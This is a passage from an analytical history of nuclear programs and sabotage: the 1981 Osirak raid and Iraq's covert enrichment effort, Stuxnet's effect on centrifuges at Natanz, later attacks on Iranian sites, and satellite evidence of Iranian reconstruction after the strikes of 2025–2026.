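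Iraq did not have the cascade. In August 1990 it had one working centrifuge and had not mastered the production of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use. The Iraq Survey Group also lists weaknesses in recovering uranium from the fuel and designing the weapon. Some UN inspectors later speculated that Iraq could have assembled a device by mid-1991, but Reiter thinks Iraq would probably have needed longer. In the fall of 1990, Kamil told Saddam that Iraq was on the threshold of a bomb, which Braut-Hegghammer says was untrue.

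Leaving aside the crash effort, estimates of when Iraq could have made its own bomb material fall in the mid-1990s. In 1990, Jafar expected the centrifuges to be ready by 1993 or 1994, when Iraq would have enough enriched uranium for one bomb and could produce another 10 kilograms a year. At that rate, a second bomb would have taken two and a half years by the IAEA's measure of how much a bomb needs. The former inspector David Albright estimated that Iraq would have enough for two bombs by 1995 and would be producing 55 kilograms a year by 1997. Both forecasts depend on machines that didn't yet exist working on schedule, and the program had missed most of its deadlines.

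### How the program ended

The air campaign that began in January 1991 largely destroyed the EMIS plants at Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat and devastated many buildings at Tuwaitha. It also damaged Al Athir and hit the plants that prepared uranium for enrichment. The bombing missed the centrifuge program. According to the Iraq Survey Group, the coalition had not found the research site at Rashidiya or the planned production site at Al Furat, so neither was on the target list. Iraq's disguise had worked, partly because the 1981 raid had led foreigners to believe the danger was over.

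After the ceasefire, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the task of finding and dismantling what remained of the program. Iraq concealed most of it in its first declaration, in April 1991. At the end of May, Kamil ordered officials to collect documents and equipment that would reveal violations of the treaty, which they moved around the country. He also had a senior scientist keep at least one full set of the documents. In June and July the IAEA seized EMIS components, and Iraq admitted to a large enrichment program. On 7 July Iraq gave the UN Secretary-General an overview that named electromagnetic, centrifuge and chemical enrichment. Iraqi workers later dug up large quantities of buried EMIS equipment and handed it over for destruction.

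The scale of the EMIS work was the biggest shock of the inspections, according to the Middle East Policy Council. Iraq disclosed its centrifuge program more slowly. It described the program as a limited research project at Tuwaitha and did not mention Rashidiya.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative reports that by 1994 the inspectors believed they had verified the complete dismantlement of the program. More came to light after Kamil defected in August 1995. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium* reports a stock of carbon fiber sufficient for more than 1,000 centrifuges, and Iraq's admission that many of its weapons teams had stayed together in what one inspector called "unreal career fields". The Iraq Survey Group, which had access to the whole country after 2003, concluded that Saddam had ended the program in 1991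 and found no concerted effort to restart it. He had tried to keep the scientists together, but their knowledge decayed over the following years.

In 1991 the coalition bombed and destroyed the plants it knew about, and inspectors with the authority to search later removed the rest. No such inspections followed Israel's 1981 raid.

### Did the raid start the program?

Braut-Hegghammer argues that the raid "triggered a covert nuclear weapons program that did not previously exist". Reiter writes more cautiously that it may have increased Saddam's commitment. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official quoted in RealClearWorld's *The New Conventional Wisdom on Osirak?* (2012), says the raid also gave Iraq's scientists a chance to organize the program better.

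The timing is the best evidence that the bombing prompted Iraq's covert enrichment effort. Jafar was back at work within three months of the raid, and the enrichment office opened within seven. Lewis notes that the Iraqi scientists agree the effort began in the days after the attack.

But Saddam had other reasons to want a bomb, and the most serious was Iran. Reiter himself writes that the Iranian revolution of 1979 had already increased Iraq's interest in nuclear weapons, and he cites Hamza's story that Saddam ordered a bomb that December. The Iraq Survey Group writes that Iraq began its enrichment effort not long after the war with Iran started. Iraq had been fighting Iran for nine months when Israel bombed Osirak in June 1981, so a program that began in early 1982 could have been a response to either country.

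The war also held the program back by draining the money it needed and delaying Iraq's big construction projects until the fighting was nearly over. Much of the growth that Reiter credits to the raid may therefore have come from the end of the eight-year war, which freed resources that a new manager, Kamil, was ready to spend. The raid explains Jafar's return and the turn to secrecy much better than it explains the thousands of staff who arrived at the end of the decade.

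Nearly all the testimony about motive comes from a handful of men who worked together and had reputations to protect. Hamza, who defected and campaigned against Saddam, is the least reliable. Kamil called him a "professional liar", and Albright, who had once written an article with him, concluded that he had begun to exaggerate, though two prominent American officials defended him. Khadduri had the opposite reason to slant his account. He opposed the American case for war, and saying that Iraq was only dabbling until Israel attacked makes the program look like self-defense. According to Musings on Iraq's *Review Unrevealed Milestones in the Iraqi National Nuclear Program 1981-1991* (2024), he and two colleagues wrote their 2011 book partly to rebut memoirs by two other scientists, which they thought were full of misinformation supporting American claims.

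The agreement Lewis describes is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds, because the witnesses were friends and colleagues, not independent sources. Other evidence supports some of their account. The enrichment office opened in January 1982, which fits the date they give for the order, and the equipment inspectors dug up in 1991 confirms what they say about the methods. Captured records of Saddam's private remarks make it harder to fully accept their claim that nobody was seriously pursuing a bomb before June 1981. But those records show that he wanted a bomb, not that anyone had begun to build one, so they don't contradict Braut-Hegghammer's account on that narrower point.

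### Did the raid keep Saddam from having a bomb in 1990?

Kenneth Pollack, a former member of the US National Security Council staff, concedes that the raid "merely set back" the program. He argues the delay was enough, because it left Saddam without a bomb during the war with Iran and the Gulf War, and the inspections that followed ended his chances of getting one. Ephraim Kam, an Israeli strategist quoted by Israel National News, thinks a nuclear Iraq would probably have deterred the United States from fighting in 1991.

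Tamsett argues that losing Osirak forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enrichment, where it ran into supply and engineering problems that it could not solve in time. Braut-Hegghammer partly agrees, calling enrichment the "more difficult and time-consuming" route. The Forward's *Lessons of Operation Opera* calls it the more promising one. Enrichment was harder to engineer, but it was more promising because no inspectors or French technicians were present. The Forward goes too far, however, in saying that Iraq was very close to having enough material for a bomb on the eve of the Gulf War, since that was true only of the fuel France and the Soviet Union had sold it.

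Tamsett also argued that the raid made foreign suppliers more wary. Reiter answers by listing what Iraq later bought, including a German flash X-ray machine, a Japanese high-speed camera and an EMIS facility built by Yugoslavs. His stronger reply is that by 1991 Iraqi scientists had not finished the explosive lenses that compress the core or the device that starts the chain reaction, and a plutonium bomb would have needed both. More plutonium in 1985 would not have solved those problems, and the team assigned to them did not form until 1987. The scientist Mahdi Obeidi also recalled flaws in Osirak's aluminum pipes that would have cost about $25 million to repair.

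Pollack could draw a better argument from the crash effort than the one he makes. If Osirak had been running in 1990, Iraq might have had a second load of French fuel at Tuwaitha, and with two fresh loads it would hardly have needed centrifuges. France might have switched to Caramel by then, and some of the fuel would have been too radioactive to handle quickly. But Iraq would have been much closer to having the material for one bomb, though it would still have lacked a working design.

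Pollack and his critics can both be right if the critics claim only that the raid enlarged Iraq's covert program, because a bigger program on a slower route may finish later. If they claim that the raid brought the bomb closer, they contradict Pollack, who is right only if Iraq would have had a bomb by 1990 without the raid. Their claim requires that Iraq without the raid would have taken longer than the program it actually built. Braut-Hegghammer expects that program would have succeeded in the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait.

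The evidence is against Pollack's date of 1990. To have a bomb by then, Iraq would have needed to divert enough plutonium or seize enough fuel, and to finish a weapon design several years before the real program had one. According to Fields in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*, Israel claimed at the time that the raid had set Iraq back at least a decade. That claim is even harder to defend, because the covert program was perhaps five years from success when that decade ended. The argument that the raid sped up Iraq's program is stronger but unproven. It depends on whether Saddam, who wanted a bomb and was fighting Iran, would have given Jafar the same order a few years later if Israel had left the reactor alone.

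## How fast Iran replaced its centrifuges after Stuxnet

Inspectors were counting the centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant while they broke, whereas historians had to piece together Iraq's recovery from captured files and the possibly self-serving memories of people involved. Between late 2009 and the spring of 2010, Natanz lost about 1,000 of its nearly 9,000 centrifuges, and Iran replaced most or all of them within about six months. The Stuxnet computer worm probably broke many of them. Yet Natanz made enriched uranium faster during those months than in the year before, and analysts still disagree about whether Stuxnet delayed Iran at all.

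### What inspectors could see

Stuxnet reached the control system of the underground plant and changed the speed of the centrifuges until some broke, while operators saw normal readings. Computer security companies discovered the worm in mid-2010. That November, Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, admitted that software had caused problems in "a limited number of our centrifuges". Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013) repeats the common view that the United States and Israel developed the worm. Neither government has officially acknowledged doing so.

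The IAEA had cameras on every doorway of the plant to catch anyone diverting material, and inspectors later examined each item that had passed through. *Iran Nuclear Facility Recovers From Cyberattack*, by the Washington Post reporter Joby Warrick, reports that over about six months the cameras recorded workers carrying out many crates of broken equipment, and then hundreds of new machines arriving. Two European diplomats with access to the agency's files told Warrick that Iran had removed 900 to 1,000 centrifuges.

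The agency's quarterly public reports don't give a total for these removals. They give the number of centrifuges installed in cascades, how many of those are "under vacuum" (usually spinning empty), and how many are being fed with uranium gas. Only the fed centrifuges are enriching anything. The reports also give the plant's output of low-enriched uranium, measured by the weight of the gas (uranium hexafluoride), about two thirds of which is uranium.

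| Date of count | Centrifuges installed | Centrifuges fed | Total output since 2007 | Average output per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2009 | About 5,400 | About 3,900 | 839 kg (to 17 November 2008) | – |
| 2 November 2009 | 8,692 | 3,936 | 1,763 kg (to 30 October) | 81 kg |
| 29 January 2010 | 8,610 | 3,772 | 2,065 kg | 115 kg |
| 24 May 2010 | 8,528 | 3,936 | 2,427 kg (to 1 May) | 120 kg |
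| 28 August 2010 | 8,856 | 3,772 | 2,803 kg (to 6 August) | 118 kg |
| 20 February 2011 | About 8,700 | About 5,100 | – | About 150 kg (year to October 2011) |

The IAEA (2009) listed 33 complete cascades at the start of this period, and the IAEA (2011) listed 53 at the end. For both dates and for August 2010, the table multiplies the number of cascades by 164, the standard number of machines in a cascade. The figures between the start and end come from the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009) and later reports under the same title, beginning with IAEA (2010). The monthly averages are Iran's own output figures divided by the time they cover, except for the last, which comes from Albright and Walrond's *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz* (2011).

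Iran's output figures are estimates, which the agency checked by weighing the cylinders of gas. From 23 November 2009 to 1 May 2010, Iran reported 619 kilograms and inspectors measured 581. For the year before, Iran reported 924 kilograms and inspectors measured 814. By either measure, average daily output rose by roughly half.

The losses barely appear in the "installed" column. In February 2010 the agency reported that by the end of January Iran had disconnected "a number of centrifuges" in 11 cascades of Unit A26, the second of the three blocks of cascades then installed. Iran had also emptied one cascade in Unit A28 and was emptying another. But the installed total had fallen by only 82 machines since November, to 8,610. That equals 52 full cascades plus half of another, so the agency must have counted all 18 cascades of Unit A26 as installed, including the 11 with disconnected machines.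 By August the total was higher than the 8,692 Iran had installed just before the breakdown.

### Why output did not fall

In November 2009 Iran was feeding uranium into only 24 of its 53 cascades. Twelve of the others, all in Unit A26, were under vacuum. By the end of January 2010 Iran had disconnected machines in 11 of that unit's cascades, while it kept feeding six. The damage visible in the reports was therefore to machines that were not enriching uranium.

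Iran was also determined that the agency's reports would show no drop in production, according to a diplomat cited by Warrick. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) suggests that centrifuges in the working cascades may have broken too and that operators replaced those first. If so, Iran's output is a poor measure of the damage it suffered, though still a good measure of how much uranium it had.

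Each centrifuge also produced more. Iran fed gas into about 3,900 to 4,900 centrifuges during 2009, and each made an average of roughly 19 grams of enriched gas a month. In 2010 the average rose to about 30 grams. The agency does not explain the improvement in its reports. Part of it may be recovery, if the worm was already disrupting the plant in the second half of 2009. Albright and colleagues write that the higher rate was still far below the IR-1's design rate, so Iran may have missed its own targets while appearing to do well.

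Iran's enrichment efficiency slipped again during 2010. Iran used 9.8 kilograms of natural uranium gas for every kilogram of enriched gas between late November 2009 and the end of January 2010, and 10.8 kilograms from then until May. Albright and colleagues saw the same pattern continue through August but did not know whether Stuxnet was responsible.

### The case that Iran lost little

Ivanka Barzashka, then at King's College London, used the IAEA's data in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) to argue that evidence of the worm's impact was "circumstantial and inconclusive". She concluded that the 2009 version was neither very effective nor well timed. This goes further than Warrick's sources, who said only that Iran had recovered quickly.

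The output figures support her. Iran's total output rose 59%, from 1,763 to 2,803 kilograms, between the end of October 2009 and early August 2010, a period that included the worst of the breakage. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Iran's low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013.

Barzashka, quoted in Datamation, also argued that Stuxnet was of "net benefit to Iran". She said the worm exposed weaknesses that Iran would otherwise have missed, and that Iran increased its capacity to make a weapon while foreigners thought they had delayed its program. Iraq had gained from the same kind of false reassurance after the Osirak raid, when foreigners assumed that its program had ended when the reactor was destroyed. In January 2011, according to Warrick, Israel's departing intelligence chief said that Iran could not have a bomb before 2015. Other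 agencies were saying that it could have one in less than a year if it expelled inspectors and began a crash program. His estimate may have rested on many things besides Stuxnet, so it is only weak evidence that the worm made governments complacent.

The claim that Stuxnet was a net benefit to Iran's program is much harder to defend than the claim that it did little. Physics Today's summary of Barzashka's article notes that Iran had more centrifuges and enriched to higher levels after the worm was discovered. But Iran began enriching above 5% on 9 February 2010, several months before the discovery, saying it needed fuel for a research reactor in Tehran. It had also started building a buried enrichment plant at Fordow by 2007, and it told the IAEA in October 2009 that it wanted a "contingency enrichment plant" that would keep working if someone attacked Natanz. Neither decision can have been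 a response to finding the worm. Barzashka would need to show that Iran tightened its defenses more, or expanded its program faster, than it would have without Stuxnet, and a rising number of centrifuges doesn't show that.

### The case that Iran lost a year of growth

The Institute accepted much of this. In a draft report that Warrick quotes, it wrote that Stuxnet had not stopped the program at Natanz or even delayed the buildup of low-enriched uranium. But it called the attack's effect "significant", according to Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on*. The Institute thought Stuxnet had delayed the plant's expansion, used up scarce machines and shaken the Iranians' confidence.

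The number of cascades Iran was feeding gives this reading some support. Albright and colleagues count 12 cascades of Unit A26 enriching uranium in June 2009, ten in August and six in November. If Unit A24 was fully in use in June, as it was in August, Iran would have been feeding 30 cascades that month, or 4,920 machines. It fed fewer than 4,000 machines for most of the next year. The number rose by about 1,000 in November 2010, and in February 2011 Iran was feeding 31 cascades. By this measure, Natanz took about 20 months to return to its June 2009 level. However, the decline began before the mass breakage, and the agency did not explain why in its reports.

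The best evidence for a delay is that the plant stopped growing. Iran installed 20 cascades between February and November 2009, bringing the total to 53. In February 2011, 15 months later, it had the same number. At its 2009 pace it would have had nearly 90, or more than 14,000 centrifuges. Iran was preparing space for more, as the IAEA reported in May 2010 that installation work was under way in five more units, none of which yet contained a centrifuge.

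This set back the plant clock, but it may not have reduced Iran's output of enriched uranium, because more than half of its existing cascades were idle. Iran might have brought those into use first even if the worm had never reached Natanz.

By a rough calculation, the idle cascades could have set Iran back four and a half months, the time it needed at its actual rate to make what they would have produced. The 12 cascades of Unit A26 that were under vacuum in November 2009 held 1,968 machines. If Iran would have started feeding all of them that month without the attack, and each had made 30 grams of enriched gas a month like the others, Iran lost about 59 kilograms a month, or some 530 kilograms by early August 2010. The setback would be about a month longer if the worm also caused the earlier decline between June and November, and close to zero if Iran had no plans to feed those cascades.

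That range fits the judgment of Jon Lindsay, a political scientist at the University of Toronto. "At best", he wrote in a passage that the Cato Institute quotes, Stuxnet produced "only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate itself". His study, *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), tested the popular thesis that the internet gives weak states an advantage over strong ones. Lindsay concluded that Stuxnet suggested the opposite, because such a complicated operation needed the resources of a powerful state and achieved only a modest result. He was right to say "at best" about output, since the agency's figures show no fall in monthly production during the worst of the breakage. But that description leaves out the halt in growth, which lasted longer.

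Enrichment at Natanz stopped completely for a short time in mid-November 2010. Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010), in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report*, asked whether Stuxnet was the reason and thought production might have fallen. Iran gave no explanation. It could have shut the plant down to repair damage or to clean the worm out of its computers.

### How many machines Iran had left

Each broken centrifuge also used up a replacement. *Iran's Nuclear Setbacks*, published by the United States Institute of Peace, estimates that Iran had materials for at most 12,000 to 15,000 IR-1 centrifuges. It had about 9,000 in place and another 2,000 had broken, which left enough for 1,000 to 4,000 more. If Stuxnet destroyed 1,000 machines, it used up between a fifth and half of the reserve Iran would otherwise have had.

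This argument weakens the Institute's other one. Even without Stuxnet, a plant that kept growing at the 2009 pace would have reached the same limit around the end of 2010, so Iran could not have sustained some of the growth it appears to have lost.

Either the limit was too low or Iran found more material abroad, which the Institute had allowed for. By the time of the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran had installed roughly 19,000 centrifuges, about 18,000 of them IR-1s. The shortage may have been real in 2010 and slowed the replacement of machines that year, but it did not determine the size of the program.

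Albright and Walrond found signs of strain that lasted longer. In the year to October 2011, Iran needed 5,860 centrifuges to produce about 150 kilograms a month. At the 2010 rate of 30 grams a month per machine, 5,000 would have been enough. Worn or badly made machines could explain the difference as easily as sabotage.

### What share of the breakage was the worm's

IR-1 centrifuges break often. Officials close to the IAEA told Albright and colleagues that failures could reach 10% a year in normal use. At that rate, about 430 of Iran's 8,692 machines would have broken in six months without any attack, or about 300 if the rate applied only to the 36 cascades that were fed or under vacuum in November 2009. Iran removed 900 to 1,000. Ordinary failures could account for a third or more of these, leaving some 500 to 700 unexplained. The unexplained number would be larger if the normal failure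 rate was below 10%.

Stuxnet is the obvious explanation for the failures, but Albright and colleagues also considered whether a batch of poorly made components in Unit A26 could have failed together. They found this less convincing because A26 had run well until mid-2009 and A24, which was built earlier, kept running. It is also unclear why faulty components would have taken so long to fail.

The timing fits the worm better. In November 2010 Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's atomic energy organization, said that "Westerners" had sent a virus to its nuclear sites "one year and several months ago", which would mean mid-2009. He also claimed that Iran had caught the virus before it did any harm, but Ahmadinejad contradicted him within a week. Iran gave the IAEA a different account, saying that the machines had stood idle for months and needed refurbishing.

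Inspectors examined the removed centrifuges but could not tell why they had failed. Iran had never let them see the plant's control equipment in enough detail to know whether Stuxnet could have worked on it. Albright and colleagues found no independent confirmation that the plant used the components Stuxnet was written to target, and they called the worm only "a reasonable explanation" for the damage. The evidence on how quickly Iran recovered is much firmer than the evidence on what caused the damage.

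### One cascade at a higher level

While Iran was still replacing machines in the main hall, it made its most important advance of the year in a much smaller pilot plant on the same site. On 9 February 2010 it began feeding low-enriched uranium into a single cascade of 164 centrifuges, and by its own measurements it reached 19.8% enrichment within two days. Five days after starting, it moved about 1,950 kilograms of low-enriched gas, most of what Natanz had ever produced, to the pilot plant as feed. According to the IAEA, Iran linked a second cascade to the first in July to waste less uranium, and by 20 August it had made 22 kilograms of gas enriched up to 20%.

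Two cascades were enough to enrich the main hall's product much of the way to weapons-grade, because most of the work of enrichment is done at the lower levels. Losing 1,000 centrifuges did not prevent this, because the plant already had a surplus.

### The assembly hall and the power cut

Saboteurs struck Natanz twice more a decade later. On 2 July 2020 an explosion and fire wrecked the building, opened in 2018, where Iran assembled its advanced centrifuges. The underground cascades kept running. Behrouz Kamalvandi, spokesman for Iran's atomic energy organization, admitted that the loss would slow production of advanced machines in the medium term and promised to replace the building with a larger one. The Institute for Science and International Security expected the damage to delay mass deployment of those machines for years.

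Iran announced that September that it was building a new hall inside the mountains near Natanz, and Rafael Grossi of the IAEA confirmed in October that work had begun. On 10 April 2021, about nine months after the fire, President Hassan Rouhani opened a replacement assembly workshop. Iran had cut off inspectors' access to its centrifuge workshops that February, so nobody outside Iran could tell how many machines the new workshop could make, or count its production the way the IAEA had counted the broken machines in 2010.

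Iran did have newer centrifuges to install. It began feeding a cascade of IR-2m machines in the underground plant in November 2020, only four months after the fire, and by late April 2021 the IAEA had counted six such cascades there, with just over 1,000 machines. But Iran had put about 1,000 IR-2m centrifuges into storage under the 2015 deal, so much of the rapid deployment was probably old stock. It is therefore weak evidence against the Institute's forecast, and of how fast Iran could build new machines after losing the hall.

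The attack on 11 April 2021, the day after Rouhani's ceremony, did far more immediate damage. An explosion cut the power to the underground plant while its centrifuges were spinning. An Iranian member of parliament said thousands of machines had been damaged. Iran blamed Israel, which did not publicly accept responsibility. On 24 May the IAEA found that Iran was feeding uranium into 20 cascades, down from 35 to 37 before the explosion, according to a senior diplomat who spoke to Reuters. The difference is about 2,500 to 3,000 centrifuges, though some may have been intact and waiting for power.

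Six weeks after the explosion, Iran had a little more than half of its cascades working. Two intelligence officials had told The New York Times that restoring production could take at least nine months. The May count can't confirm or refute that forecast, and Iran planned to upgrade the plant rather than restore it. Its foreign ministry said that the broken machines were all IR-1s and that Iran would replace them with better models. A cascade of 164 IR-6 centrifuges, at 6 units of separative work each, does as much separative work as 1,230 IR-1s, or seven and a half cascades of them. Iran could therefore replace many old machines with far fewer new ones and end up with more capacity than before.

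Two days after the power cut, Iran told the IAEA that it would enrich uranium to 60%, a level it had never reached. Iran began that week, again in the pilot plant and with only a few advanced cascades. Rouhani presented the step as a response to the sabotage.

His account is convenient for Iran, and the attack may not have been the only cause. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had said in February 2021, seven weeks before the explosion, that Iran might enrich to 60% if it needed to. Iran had been enriching to 20% since January, under a law its parliament passed after the killing of the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh. It had also just begun talks in Vienna about reviving the 2015 deal, where higher enrichment gave it leverage. The sabotage probably determined when Iran began enriching to 60%, a step its leaders were already considering. Over the next four years, Iran built up the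 stock of 60% uranium that it held when Israel and the United States bombed Natanz in June 2025.

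## What inspectors and satellite images show in Iran since June 2025

When centrifuges broke at Natanz in 2009 and 2010, inspectors' cameras recorded workers carrying the wreckage out and bringing new machines in. Inspectors have no such record of what happened after June 2025. Iran has not let them back into any nuclear site that Israel or the United States bombed that month, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Most of what outsiders know therefore comes from satellite images, which show ruined enrichment plants that Iran has mostly left alone and new construction inside mountains nearby. The images can't show where Iran keeps its uranium enriched to 60%.

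### Natanz and Fordow

The underground plant at Natanz held 102 of Iran's 126 centrifuge cascades, and 83 of them were enriching uranium in May 2025, according to the Arms Control Association. On 13 June Israel destroyed the smaller pilot plant above ground and the building that supplied the complex with electricity. The United States then dropped two GBU-57s, 30,000-pound bombs built to explode deep underground. In *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*, Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso laid a photograph of the halls under construction over one taken after the attack and concluded that the bombs had probably gone straight into the enrichment hall.

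By November 2025, Iran had filled in the hole and capped it, but had repaired none of the damaged buildings. Workers had also spread at least 19 chillers from the cooling system around the site, probably to protect them from another strike. The scattered chillers are better evidence than the damaged buildings that the underground plant was idle, because Iran would need the chillers to run the plant.

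Fordow was much smaller, with 16 cascades, but it made most of the 60% uranium. In the last quarter before the war it produced 166 kilograms, compared with 19 at the Natanz pilot plant. The United States dropped 12 GBU-57 bombs on it. The plant reportedly lies at least 80 meters down, and the bomb can reportedly penetrate about 60. CSIS's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (2026) explains that the bombers aimed at the ventilation shafts, which carried the blast down into the plant. In late July 2025 Iran built roads to the bomb holes and set up a crane, probably to assess the damage. It then filled the holes and removed the crane.

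Nobody outside Iran is known to have seen either hall since. The IAEA wrote in September 2025 that it "expected" very significant damage at Fordow. The Institute for Science and International Security, the Washington group that Albright leads, concluded that the strikes had destroyed or disabled all of Iran's nearly 22,000 installed centrifuges, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). This inference is sound because spinning centrifuges break easily. But it covers only the machines Iran had installed, and Iran had been making centrifuges faster than it installed them.

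More strikes hit Natanz in the war that began on 28 February 2026. Within days, two of them had hit access points to the underground plant, according to Reuters' *Satellite imagery shows apparent attack on Iranian nuclear site, report says* (2026). New Kerala's *US-Israeli strikes at Natanz nuclear site in Iran* (2026) reported that the Institute for the Study of War, another Washington research group, saw severe damage to at least three buildings. El Español's *Nuevas imágenes satelitales revelan un faraónico complejo subterráneo en Irán* (2026) reports several rounds of bombing there during the war. In July, Iran had still not repaired the access points at Natanz, and soil still blocked the tunnels at Fordow, according to Israel Hayom's *What is Iran's secretive Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site* (2026).

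Attacks also damaged Iran's possible route to plutonium. Israel struck the unfinished Khondab reactor in June 2025, and an attack on 29 March 2026 severely damaged the heavy water plant beside it. The IAEA reported this in a confidential November 2026 document, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published in Persian as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026).

### Isfahan, above and below ground

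At Isfahan, Iran turned uranium into the gas that centrifuges use. On 13 June 2025 Israel destroyed the conversion plant and a line for making uranium metal that had never been used. The United States later fired cruise missiles at the entrances to a tunnel complex under a nearby mountain. General Dan Caine, the top US military officer, reportedly told members of Congress that the tunnels were too deep for even the GBU-57 bomb to destroy.

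Iran had cleared some roads among the surface buildings by November 2025 but rebuilt nothing. In February 2026 an analyst at Albright's institute told the Australian broadcaster ABC that Iran had "no capability to create uranium hexafluoride", as NZCity reported. Lacking that capability would hamper a large enrichment plant, which needs a constant supply of new gas, much more than work on a bomb, because the 60% uranium is already gas. For a bomb, Iran would need to enrich that gas further and then convert it to metal. The Arms Control Association expects that Iran could restore its ability to make the metal fairly quickly, since it had already built one metal line and made small amounts in a laboratory.

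The tunnels are the only bombed enrichment-related site where satellites recorded sustained work in 2025. Albright and colleagues tracked three entrances. Iran probably regained access through the northern one in late June, then closed it for several weeks while workers strengthened it. Around 22 July they removed most of the soil, and vehicles began to come and go. By November the northern entrance appeared open, behind two thick barriers placed so that a cruise missile could not fly straight in. Iran had also cleared soil from the middle entrance but left the southern one buried.

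By February 2026 Iran had buried all three tunnel entrances (Delrue 2026, *Satellite images Show Iran Repairing and Fortifying Sites Amid US Tensions*). They were still blocked in July. Anything that was inside when Iran closed the tunnels is probably still there, because digging it out would take heavy machinery and leave marks that satellites can detect. But Iran could have removed things earlier, in the months when vehicles could reach the northern entrance.

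### Workshops and scientists

Israel also attacked the plants that made centrifuge parts. The most important was at Karaj, west of Tehran. After a drone attack there in 2021, Iran moved its manufacturing to Isfahan and later repaired Karaj, which resumed making non-rotating parts. Bombs destroyed the Karaj site in June 2025 and also hit Isfahan. Five months later, Iran had not cleared the debris at Karaj. Albright and colleagues judged that Iran could no longer make centrifuges in significant numbers. Their judgment covers only the workshops they know about, and inspectors had not had access to any of the workshops for more than four years before the strikes.

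The number of scientists killed in June 2025 is uncertain. The Arms Control Association counted at least 14 in July 2025. Albright's institute later counted 19 senior scientists and argued that the program had lost its "most capable and experienced personnel", according to the Washington Free Beacon's *'This Time the Israeli Effort Is Different'*. Neither count shows how many qualified people remain or whom they have trained. Outsiders can confirm the loss of a workshop from photographs, but they know about the loss of expertise mainly from the governments involved and Iranian death notices.

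The 2026 war added to these losses. Albright's institute found in May that the war had done little new damage to enrichment sites because Israel and the United States had concentrated on sites linked to building a weapon, according to The Jerusalem Post. One was Min Zadai, which analysts suspect was important to Iran's recovery after June 2025. The institute also reported that the strikes had killed more nuclear personnel (Vilches Arguello, 2026, *US, Israel Cripple Iran’s Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows*). US intelligence agencies nevertheless judged the damage to the nuclear program "minimal", according to Middle East Eye's *US intel says war Iran has not set back Iran's nuclear programme* (2026).

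### Pickaxe Mountain

Pickaxe Mountain, or Kuh-e Kolang Gaz La, is a granite ridge 2 kilometers south of Natanz. Iran began tunneling there to replace the centrifuge assembly hall it lost to sabotage in 2020. The new workshop was meant to make several thousand advanced centrifuges a year. Albright and colleagues think the halls could be large enough for an enrichment plant too.

Neither Israel nor the United States struck the tunnels in June 2025. In early March 2026 a strike, presumably by Israel, hit a vehicle outside the site, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in WHMI's *Iran's hidden mountain nuclear site raises urgent threat*. In July President Donald Trump said the United States would hit the area "pretty soon", but in September CSIS described the site as one of the few Iranian nuclear sites that the United States had not struck.

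Between June and September 2025, Iran finished a security fence at the site, extended several tunnel entrances and dug faster. CSIS then compared six years of radar and optical images and found more traffic on the site's roads in 2026 than in any earlier year. Workers were paving roads, hardening entrances with concrete, and flattening or removing the piles of rock dug from the tunnels. CSIS concluded that Iran had probably moved from digging to fitting out the interior.

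What Iran has put inside Pickaxe Mountain is in dispute. *Israel Believes Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain* (Norman, Peled and Ward, 2026) reports that Israeli intelligence thinks Iran moved thousands of centrifuges there after the June 2025 war. In July 2026 Trump said the United States was watching the site and saw no activity (CP24, *What is Pickaxe Mountain, the Iranian nuclear-linked site threatened by Trump*, 2026). CSIS could neither confirm nor refute the Israeli claim, but it doubted that Iran was enriching uranium there, because all the vehicles in its images were for construction and Iran had not tightened security inside the fence.

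Even if Israel is right, Iran may have moved the centrifuges into a tunnel only to protect them. The move would still matter a great deal, because Iran would need the machines to make its 60% uranium usable in a bomb, and any surviving workshops would not have to make new ones.

A second, older set of tunnels nearby dates from 2007, and Iran has never explained it. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Update on Iran's Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant* describes a truck leaving the area on the morning of 18 June 2025, four days before the American bombing. Iran later rushed to reinforce the entrances with concrete. The Institute asks whether Iran had moved uranium or equipment into the tunnels. One truck is weak evidence, though Iran's haste to protect the entrances suggests that it values whatever is inside.

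### Parchin and a new site in the mountains

Taleghan 2, a building in the Parchin military complex near Tehran, belonged to the Amad Plan, Iran's weapons program before 2003. An attack destroyed it in the fall of 2024, and Iran was already rebuilding it when the June 2025 war began. By November 2025 the new building, 40 meters by 17, contained a large cylinder. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Satellite Imagery Shows Possible High Explosives Containment Vessel at Taleghan 2* (2025) suggested that it might be a chamber for testing explosives, which would be useful in developing a nuclear weapon.

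The word "possible" in that title matters because engineers also test explosives in steel chambers for other purposes, and images of the outside can't show which kind of test Iran plans. The site's history makes a weapons purpose more likely than the cylinder's shape alone would. In January 2026 Iran was encasing the arched roof in concrete and had piled earth on the hill above. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026) expected Iran to use the earth to bury the building.

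Images also show work at several other sites linked to weapons research that Israel bombed in June 2025. At three or more of them, Iran cleared debris and apparently salvaged equipment. Albright and colleagues suggest that Iran was preparing to rebuild or removing evidence, and the images fit both explanations.

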